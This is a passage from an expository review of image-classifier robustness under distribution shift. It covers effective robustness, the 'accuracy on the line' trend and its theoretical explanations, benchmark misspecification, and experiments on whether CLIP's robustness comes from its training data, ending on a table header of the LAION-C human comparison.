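Using several standard sets also has practical limits. Researchers need to know what each model was trained on, which rules out OpenAI's original CLIP and other models with private data. Shi and colleagues compared only two training sets at a time, because each additional one would require many more models to fit the baseline. Among models trained on the same data, the one-set and two-set measures can give different rankings. Kendall's tau between the rankings ranged from 0.31 to 0.97 for ImageNet-trained models but was as low as −0.49 for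 LAION models. The team therefore recommends the two-set version mainly for comparing models with different training data.

### A ratio with the same name

Some recent work uses "effective robustness" for a simpler quantity, shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines it this way and warns readers that the name already has another meaning. For Taori and colleagues' two models, the ratios are

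A: 75 ÷ 80 = 0.94

B: 76 ÷ 90 = 0.84

The ratio ranks A above B, as the fitted baseline does. It can be calculated without other models and is easy to explain as the share of a model's accuracy that remains after the shift. But it does not control for the fact that more accurate models usually keep a larger share of their accuracy, so three models that lie exactly on the invented baseline have different ratios.

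| Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Ratio | Effective robustness from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.6% | 13.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 80% | 67.9% | 12.1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 90% | 81.4% | 8.6 | 0.90 | 0 |

A method that only made models more accurate would therefore seem to make them more robust. The share of accuracy a model keeps under shift and its effective robustness can agree when differences are large, as Crabbé and colleagues found when they computed both for CLIP and ImageNet-trained models. The ImageNet-trained models typically kept less than half of their accuracy on five shifted sets and also had no effective robustness above the baseline.

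The two measures led to opposite conclusions in Ponnock's study. He trained small vision transformers to copy another network's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that network draws on, and stopped some runs much earlier than others. Across 15 runs, the ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with the length of training. When Ponnock used a fitted baseline instead, the correlation became negative. Longer training had raised shifted accuracy, but by less than the baseline predicted from the rise in standard accuracy.

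The size of the negative correlation depended on which models were in the baseline. It was −0.56 with all 24 final models, −0.69 without the runs that used an additional training penalty, and −0.85 without any of the attention-copying models. Ponnock cautions that 24 models with standard accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few and too similar to estimate a baseline well. His main conclusions rest on models with nearly equal standard accuracy, for which the ratio and the fitted baseline give the same ranking.

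## Why accuracy on shifted images tracks standard accuracy

Effective robustness compares a model with a fitted trend, so it makes sense only if ordinary models' accuracies follow one. Taori and colleagues found such a trend on most of their ImageNet test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for it much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. That title is now the usual name for the pattern in which accuracy on shifted images rises predictably with standard accuracy across models.

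This pattern is puzzling. If classifiers rely on spurious correlations, the models that exploit them best should score high on the standard test set and low on a shifted one, yet the two scores tend to rise together. Some researchers take this to mean that relying on spurious correlations seldom does much harm in practice. Others think that most shifted test sets don't lower the scores of models that rely on them.

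### How widely the pattern holds

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour methods to recent neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training data against its accuracy on shifted images, using the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, and behaves much like the logit.

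| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes drawn from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
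| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite test is demanding because a model's score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. On CIFAR-10, longer training, different settings and more training images all moved models along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the training set stayed on the line.

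The trend was weak for random pixel noise on CIFAR-10, with an r² of only 0.44. It also broke down on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The trend was also irregular on a different split of the wildlife data.

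### Why similar models fall on a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy from two assumptions. The first is that a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly every image that a less accurate model does. The second is that the shift doesn't greatly change how often each kind of disagreement between models occurs.

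Suppose three models classify 60, 70 and 80 of 100 standard images correctly, and the better models get right every image that the weaker ones do. The images then fall into four groups: 60 that all three models get right, 10 that only the better two get right, 10 that only the best gets right, and 20 that all three miss. Now suppose the shift can change each middle group's share of the images by at most a fifth, to between 8% and 12%, while the other two groups can change freely. If the first three groups become 45%, 12% and 9% of the shifted set, the models score 45%, 57% and 66%. Plotted against standard accuracy, a straight line from the weakest model to the strongest passes through 55.5% at the middle model, only 1.5 points below its actual score.

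The general argument follows the same steps. Let a be the difference in standard accuracy between the first two models, and b the difference between the second and third. On a plot of the two accuracies, the slope from one model to the next is the factor by which the shift has changed the group of images that separates them. If a group can shrink by at most a proportion δ₁ and grow by at most δ₂, both slopes lie between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂. Two slopes that close together cannot make a sharp bend:

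distance of the middle model from the line ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) × ab ÷ (a + b)

In the example, this gives 0.4 × 100 ÷ 20 = 2 points. The formula does not include the images that all models get right, so those images can become much rarer, lowering every score, and the models will still lie on a line.

Neither assumption is enough alone. If the first middle group quadrupled to 40% of the shifted set, the models could score 50%, 90% and 90%, far from a line. Mania and Sra also construct three models with the same standard accuracies whose mistakes are independent. For these models, a shift that is by their measure as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can put the middle model 16.3 points off the line. With nested models, the limit would be 5.5 points.

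Real ImageNet models are nearly nested. For each pair of the 66 models in the ImageNetV2 experiment, Mania and Sra measured the share of images that only the less accurate model got right. This share was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for 76% of the pairs. It would be 14% for two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent mistakes. The theory assumes this similarity without explaining it. It also allows much more scatter than the results show.

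Miller and colleagues offer a more geometric account, in which two classes form round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For any fixed linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

If α ÷ γ is 0.7, standard accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% become about 72%, 82% and 88%. The random movement has little effect on accuracy because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. The theory also predicts a weaker fit if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which could explain the poor fit for random noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the CIFAR-10 images, r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

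Under both accounts, spurious correlations can break the linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy. A feature that models have learned to rely on is not a random direction, and a shift that makes it misleading lowers the accuracy of the models that use it most heavily. In Mania and Sra's terms, images that weaker models get right and stronger models get wrong are rare in the standard set, but such a shift would make them common.

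### Test sets that do not penalise the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most robustness benchmarks involve no shift of this kind. They call a benchmark misspecified if researchers use it to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, but doing so does not lower a model's accuracy on the shifted images. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one condition for a reliable test. The link between the non-causal feature and the label must either reverse on the shifted set or become weak enough relative to the noise.

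An invented example with two features shows how the condition works. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The first feature, the object's shape, equals m × y plus random noise. The second, the background, equals y plus noise on the standard set and r × y plus noise on the shifted set. Here r is 1 if the background is as informative as before, 0 if it has become uninformative, and −1 if its link with the label has reversed. Both noises are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A model adds the shape to w times the background and answers with the sign of the total, so

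standard accuracy = Φ((m + w) ÷ √(1 + w²))

shifted accuracy = Φ((m + r × w) ÷ √(1 + w²))

The table gives the accuracies of three models with m = 1.

| Weight on background (w) | Standard | Shifted, r = 0.8 | Shifted, r = 0 | Shifted, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

With r = 0.8, models that use the background do better on both the standard and shifted sets, so a method that taught a model to ignore the background would look like a failure. Models that use the background do worse on the shifted set when it is misleading (r = −1), and also when it is merely uninformative (r = 0). With m = 1, standard accuracy peaks at w = 1 and shifted accuracy at w = r. For r between 0 and 1, shifted accuracy therefore rises with standard accuracy until w reaches r, then falls as standard accuracy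 keeps rising. When r is close to 1, the fall is too short to notice.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions, so a strong rising trend is a warning sign that the benchmark does not meet them. In the two-feature example, however, the trend disappears only if the models differ in how much they use the background. If they all have w = 0.5 but differ in how well they recognise shapes, the trend remains even when the background's link to the label reverses.

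| Skill with shapes (m) | Standard | Shifted, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1.5 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% |

On the probit scale, these models lie exactly on a rising line, even though the shortcut lowers each model's accuracy by 8 to 31 points. A falling trend is therefore better evidence about a benchmark than a rising one. A rising trend may mean that the shift is harmless or that all the models rely on the shortcut to a similar degree.

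Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. Colored MNIST is a simple case that meets the reversal condition. *OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes how the dataset's makers coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour is correlated with the label in training and the correlation is reversed at test time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard training methods kept high accuracy on the two groups of digits that preserved the correlation and did poorly on the group that reversed it.

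ImageNetV2 and the satellite images would fail as tests of spurious correlations under the trend criterion, though ImageNetV2 was built for a different purpose. A method designed to remove shortcuts could therefore work as intended and show no gain on either dataset. To find better tests, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change the usual links between features and labels without intervention by researchers.

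### Falling trends on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where accuracy on shifted images falls as standard accuracy rises, because the models they compared were too similar. Working mainly with Camelyon17, they took ten copies of one network that differed only in their random training seed, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data.

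For nearly every copy, longer retraining raised accuracy on the training hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new hospital. The differences in standard accuracy were small, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a much wider range of standard accuracy, and accuracy on the new hospital clearly rose with standard accuracy at first and then fell.

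Plotting the same data differently can hide the pattern. When Teney and colleagues put all ten copies on one plot and kept only the models retrained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical streak because the models had similar standard accuracy but widely varying accuracy on shifted images. Earlier researchers had mostly varied the network's design, but different designs often learn similar features. This matches the two-feature example, where a falling trend appears only among models that use the background to different degrees.

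Teney and colleagues found that shifted accuracy fell as standard accuracy rose, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets, this time without the penalty for similarity. On two of them, standard and shifted accuracy clearly peaked at different points in training. A researcher who picks models by standard accuracy would therefore discard the ones that cope best with the shift. But the Camelyon17 models with the best shifted accuracy came largely from a procedure that sacrifices standard accuracy to produce variety. They are proof that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence of how often it arises among models that people would ordinarily train.

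### Searching for images that reverse the trend

A rising trend across a whole test set can also conceal a falling one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search procedure, OODSelect, to find such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models classified each shifted image correctly. The procedure gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

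correlation(standard accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The first term decreases as the trend turns downward. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the subset close to a chosen size S. The team repeated the search for many sizes and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

The table lists the largest reversed subset in each dataset. VLCS contains images of everyday objects from four older collections, PACS uses sketches as its shifted set, and Terra Incognita contains photos of animals taken by automatic cameras. CivilComments is a text dataset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

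| Shifted set | Correlation on the whole set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
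| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The result is strongest for the chest X-rays, where both correlations are close to −1 on a subset of 40,000 images, more than half of the set. The results for PACS and hospital 5 are much weaker than they first appear, because the rank correlation stays positive. Both correlations reach −0.3 only on subsets of at most 15,000 images for hospital 5, a tenth of the set, and at most 20 images for PACS.

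The high correlations on the whole Camelyon17 sets are surprising, since Miller and colleagues had found no precise trend in that dataset. The corresponding rank correlations are lower, at 0.81 and 0.48, so a minority of very good or very bad models may account for much of the apparent line. Whether researchers find accuracy on the line in a benchmark can evidently depend on which models they include.

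In some datasets, the selected images share recognisable features. In Terra Incognita, the search left out photographs that resemble the training images, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, and selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Among the chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. One category of lung-lining findings appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole set. The difference between the subset and the remaining X-rays is larger than these figures suggest, because the subset makes up most of the whole set.

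### Whether the search creates its own result

Because a procedure that searches for a falling trend could find one by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues selected images with 60% of the models, chose settings with another 20%, and computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. If the image subsets reflected only chance patterns in the first group's answers, the reversal should have vanished in the models not used in the search.

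The held-out models had the same training data and often similar designs, so they could still share peculiarities with the first group. The team therefore also selected images using some families of networks and tested on other families. The reversal weakened but remained. It did not appear in vision-language models that had no training on these datasets' labels, for which the correlation on the selected images was between +0.62 and +1.00. This difference would be expected if the other models had learned their shortcuts from the datasets' own training images, although the vision-language models may have seen some of those images elsewhere.

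A large subset of images can reverse the ranking of two models even when few of its images favour the new leader, and testing on held-out models does not rule this out. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 images right and model B gets 80. Both are right on 61, only A is right on 9, only B is right on 19, and both are wrong on 11. If a search drops the 19 images that only B gets right, A scores 70 out of 81 on the rest and B scores 61 out of 81. The ranking has reversed on 81 of the original 100 images, although only 9 of them favour A and the two models do equally well on the other 72. New models that resemble A and B would show the same reversal.

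For the same reason, the 77% figure for chest X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of the patients. A random subset of the same size keeps the rising trend. The search also found almost nothing in PACS, so the method does not succeed on every dataset. But the studies would be easier to interpret if they reported how many images individually favour the less accurate models.

The evidence that the selected images share a meaning is uneven. Searches for different subset sizes chose sets of images that overlap more than random selections would, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that the images have anything visible in common. The team also had language and vision models describe the selected images, but found the descriptions unreliable. One description of the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions", which is implausible. Patient metadata provides better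 support, but with tens of thousands of images, even a small difference in prevalence will be statistically significant.

Label errors are another possible cause. In a task with two answers, a model is marked wrong for reading a mislabelled image correctly and marked right for misreading it. Better models therefore score worse on mislabelled images, which is the pattern OODSelect searches for. Four of the seven shifted sets have only two answers, including the one with the largest reversed subset. Hospitals can also differ in what they record as a finding, and the chest X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines.

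Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by examining the images that most models got wrong. The correlation on these images was usually near zero, but it was −0.44 on the 7,500 most-missed chest X-rays, and the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 most-missed images from hospital 5. Mislabeled images also don't necessarily fall in the most-missed group, because weak models will often predict the wrong label. Guo's finding that selecting images models fail on collects wrong labels is another reason for caution.

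None of this proves that label errors produced the subsets, and such errors would not obviously explain why the search tended to select infrared photographs of bobcats. Noise in the training data can also contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the trend negative. A direct test of the label-error explanation would be to have specialists relabel a sample of the selected images and a sample of the rest, without knowing which was which.

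### How common harmful shifts are

The rising line may only reflect that shifts which punish shortcuts are unusual. Mania and Sra's theory fits this explanation, since it predicts a line whenever the shift is moderate. The satellite and wildlife images fit it too, since they come from practical applications and were not designed to produce a line. Teney and colleagues quote an earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which covered many datasets and "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

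Salaudeen and colleagues reply that average accuracy can be high even when a shortcut harms a particular group. A bias that is widespread in society will probably be present in both the training images and the shifted ones, so a model that exploits it will appear to generalise well. This is a strong argument against using the line as proof that models don't rely on shortcuts. It doesn't show that shortcuts usually lower overall accuracy, and on most of the full test sets they evidently don't lower it enough to reverse the trend.

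Counting the benchmarks on each side cannot settle the matter, because they aren't a random sample of the situations in which people use classifiers. Someone choosing a model for next year's satellite images has good reason to start with the one that has the highest standard accuracy. A hospital can't safely do the same based on a correlation of 0.85 across all patients, because the models that did better overall did worse on some sick patients.

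## Experiments that control the training data

CLIP scores far above the trend line for ImageNet-trained models, but test scores alone cannot show why. CLIP may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or the test images may have been familiar because its training set contained many like them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers remove or swap part of the training set, train a new model from scratch, and give it the same tests.

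### Why CLIP's scores looked like robustness

CLIP learns from images paired with text from the web. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 randomly chosen snippets, the text that came with a given image. The model converts images and texts into lists of numbers. Training moves the lists for a matching image and text closer together and the lists for mismatched ones further apart. Researchers call this a contrastive objective. To build a classifier, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description best fits the image.

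OpenAI conjectured that ordinary classifiers perform worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggest because they are optimised for a single benchmark. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels, so OpenAI considered its scores a better guide to real performance. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) list one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models at 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. They estimate that a model trained on ImageNet, with 68% accuracy on that benchmark, would classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly.

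A model that was not trained on ImageNet may still have been trained on many drawings. ImageNet's annotators rejected drawings, but nobody removed them from CLIP's training set. Without such exposure, a model can perform poorly. OpenAI reported that CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test set, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributed this to poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover.

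### Which part of CLIP's recipe matters

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of its effective robustness separately.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that trained models on random subsets | None, although accuracy fell |
| Captions during training | The same ImageNet pictures, with captions or with class labels | None on most test sets |
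| Descriptions of classes at test time | Over a hundred runs with different wordings | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive objective | Several contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet's pictures | Little or none |
| Choice of training images | YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, instead of ImageNet | A consistent gain |

Testing the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from there for 463,622 training images. It then trained one network on these captions and another of the same design on the labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the trained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. These models were weak classifiers (the best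 captions gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet), so the experiment does not rule out that captions help at a larger scale. Crabbé and colleagues also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on this captioned dataset.

With YFCC, the team tried to match CLIP while using as little language as possible. It first trained a network on nearly 15 million images without their captions. It then kept the 1.7 million images whose title or description mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, and used that class as the label. The resulting classifier had similar effective robustness to CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while CLIP scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

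In the wording experiments, some descriptions raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random answers had the same effect. For example, on the hypothetical baseline used earlier, a model with 80% standard accuracy has 67.9% shifted accuracy. If it guesses on half the images, its scores fall to about 40% and 34%. A model on the baseline with 40% standard accuracy would have about 30% shifted accuracy, so guessing raises the model's effective robustness by about four points.

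Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution (the images a model learns from) accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Their evidence against the other four possible causes is strong, but it is less specific about how the training distribution improves robustness. Shi and colleagues later found that most of the YFCC models' apparent advantage disappears when the comparison includes a second standard test set, drawn from YFCC. A more diverse training distribution could help by teaching more general features or simply by including pictures like those in the test.

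### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches between training and test images explained CLIP's scores. They first removed duplicates from LAION-400M, the public dataset used to train the open versions of CLIP, which left about 200 million images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numbers a trained CLIP model produces for each. Images with the same content and style score close to 1.

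CLIP recognised 69% of the test sketches that had near-copies in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest match was remote. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's own validation images, of which 0.14% had near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% had them in ImageNet's training set.

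The team then removed enough images to make LAION no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. If s(t, x) is the similarity between a test image t and a LAION image x, the rule removes x if, for any test image,

s(t, x) > highest s(t, z) among ImageNet's training images z

If the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6, the team would remove LAION drawings with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the sketch and keep one at 0.5, unless it was too close to another test image. The team also added ImageNet's training images to LAION so that the closest match to each test image was the same in both collections.

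| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

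Removing the training images that closely matched the sketches lowered CLIP's score on them by 5.4 points. With those images included, CLIP had scored about 36 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model, so the close matches accounted for roughly 15% of its advantage. For ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, removing the training images closest to each set changed the score on that set by less than a point.

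Mayilvahanan and colleagues inferred that CLIP learns more general features because its training data is large and diverse. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that CLIP does not depend mainly on near-copies of test images. Removing close matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and other objects in the training set, as the team acknowledged. Measuring how CLIP handles an unfamiliar style would require removing every image in that style, and they doubted that anyone could define or detect a style reliably enough to do so.

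### Removing a whole kind of picture

Some of the same researchers attempted this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divided LAION into natural images and "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They sorted the images by texture, counting those that preserve fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. Collages, pictures of text and other doubtful cases went into a third, ambiguous group.

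The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The classifiers accepted an image only above a confidence threshold at which they had been 98% correct on a validation sample. This discarded nearly two thirds of the 200 million images as uncertain, but left two fairly pure collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The team also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because at least 5% of the images in several of them, including ImageNet-R, were of the wrong kind.

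It then trained the same CLIP design from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The "natural" column averages five cleaned test sets of ordinary pictures, and the "rendition" column averages seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural | Rendition |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
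| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training set contained none (17.8 ÷ 39.6 = 0.45). The proportional loss was about the same with training sets of only 4 million images. The third row is the most convincing control. Replacing 13 million of the photographs left by the filter with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed it on natural images, which makes it unlikely that the loss came from a dull or narrow set of photographs.

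In a fresh sample of LAION images, only 95% of those the filter accepted as natural were natural, so LAION-Natural may contain a few million ambiguous pictures or renditions. These would tend to raise the natural-only model's score on renditions, so a purer training set might lower that score further.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalising to new kinds of picture. That conclusion is fair for renditions, but their results for new photographs are different. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so exposure to drawings doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on these datasets.

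### How both results can hold

The two experiments asked different questions of much the same data, and the pictures left in each training set explain most of the difference.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Images closer to a test image than any in ImageNet | Everything not confidently identified as natural |
| Images left | About 189 million | 57 million |
| Renditions left | At least 12 million | Very few |
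| Main result | ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8% | Average on seven rendition sets fell from 39.6% to 17.8% |

When the 2024 team ran its classifiers on the LAION images left after the 2023 removal, at least 6.4% were renditions, down from at least 7.9% before it. These minimum figures suggest that the 2023 rule removed only about a quarter of LAION's renditions. It removed sketches that closely matched test images but left millions of others, from which CLIP could learn how line drawings represent objects.

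The 2024 results also suggest why losing a quarter of the renditions did so little harm. The random sample of LAION contained at least 4.5 million renditions, roughly a third as many as the mixture with 13 million, yet it scored only about a point lower. Some of its ambiguous images probably helped too. Once CLIP has trained on a few million pictures in a style, more of them add little, particularly if it has also trained on many photographs. The drops in the table are not directly comparable because the studies used training sets of different sizes and averaged over different test sets.

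Researchers have been slow to change how they describe these benchmarks. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch among its out-of-distribution tests.

### New styles and new combinations

If CLIP needs drawings in its training set, it may not need drawings of every class it is tested on. For example, it might recognize sketches of dogs after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by adding pictures from DomainNet to a set of captioned photographs. DomainNet shows the same classes in several styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. They kept the total size of the training sets similar and always tested on the same classes in the style under study.

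The table gives accuracy on sketches. "Other classes" are on DomainNet's list but not in the test, and "outside classes" are not on the list.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of outside classes | 27.1% |
| All other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
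| All other styles, and sketches of outside classes | 36.9% |
| All other styles, and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training CLIP on a variety of styles raised its accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even when the training data contained no sketches. This suggests that CLIP can generalise to a new style if it is trained on enough others. Its accuracy was still 14 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on sketches of the tested classes.

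Adding sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1% with the other styles present and from 19.5% to 19.2% without them. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut in which CLIP learns that a sketch always shows one of the limited group of classes it has seen sketched. It may then call a sketched dog a cat when "cat" is a possible answer, because it has seen sketched cats but no sketched dogs.

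To test this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of outside classes, which could never be wrong answers in the test. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points, well above what CLIP achieved with no sketches. The original decline was small, but the recovery is large enough to take the explanation seriously. Part of the recovery might come from the new drawings' different source rather than their different classes.

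The same approach failed on "quickdraw" pictures, which are very simple doodles. A CLIP model trained with many styles and some doodles recognised 50.7% of doodles in classes it had seen as doodles, and 1.7% in classes it hadn't. Removing style names from the captions did not help. The parts of the network that contributed most to each answer overlapped less between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. This fits the idea that CLIP learned doodles as a separate task, but does not show that the lower overlap caused the failure.

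Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's scores stayed high in the 2023 pruning experiment because the model could combine familiar classes with familiar styles. This is plausible, but the pruning rule worked image by image, so some sketches of the tested classes may have remained in the training data. In that case, CLIP would not have needed to combine classes and styles. Kempf and colleagues also used much smaller training sets, starting from between half a million and ten million captioned images.

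One result from Kempf and colleagues qualifies the claim that captions don't matter. Ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles also improved with variety, but CLIP still outperformed them. The researchers mention richer captions as a possible reason. The choice of images still appears to have the larger effect, though language may help a model use them.

### LAION-C

Instead of removing familiar images from the training set, researchers can build a test from images that no training set is likely to contain. *LAION-C*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, does this for altered images. It reports that searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up matching pictures, so a high ImageNet-C score from a model trained on web-scale data may reflect familiarity with those corruptions.

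They designed six artificial distortions instead, each at five strengths, and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures to produce about 131,000 test images. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so that people could take the same test. They also removed pictures that contained objects from two different classes.

The LAION-C paper measures how new its distortions are with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the averages and spread of the features a network finds in them. A larger distance means the collections are less alike. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also notes that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions are new. The researchers chose distortions that troubled models in early trials, and set the highest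 strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. Images can also be hard for reasons other than novelty, such as the stickers that cover between 66% and 92% of the object.

The distorted images retain enough information to be classified. When the team fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on training pictures with the same six distortions, its average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted ones went from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gain of about 30 points also directly measures how much training on the same distortions can add to a robustness score without improving recognition of undistorted pictures.

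For the human comparison, 19 students each classified 600 images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table compares the students with the best of 18 models on each distortion.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
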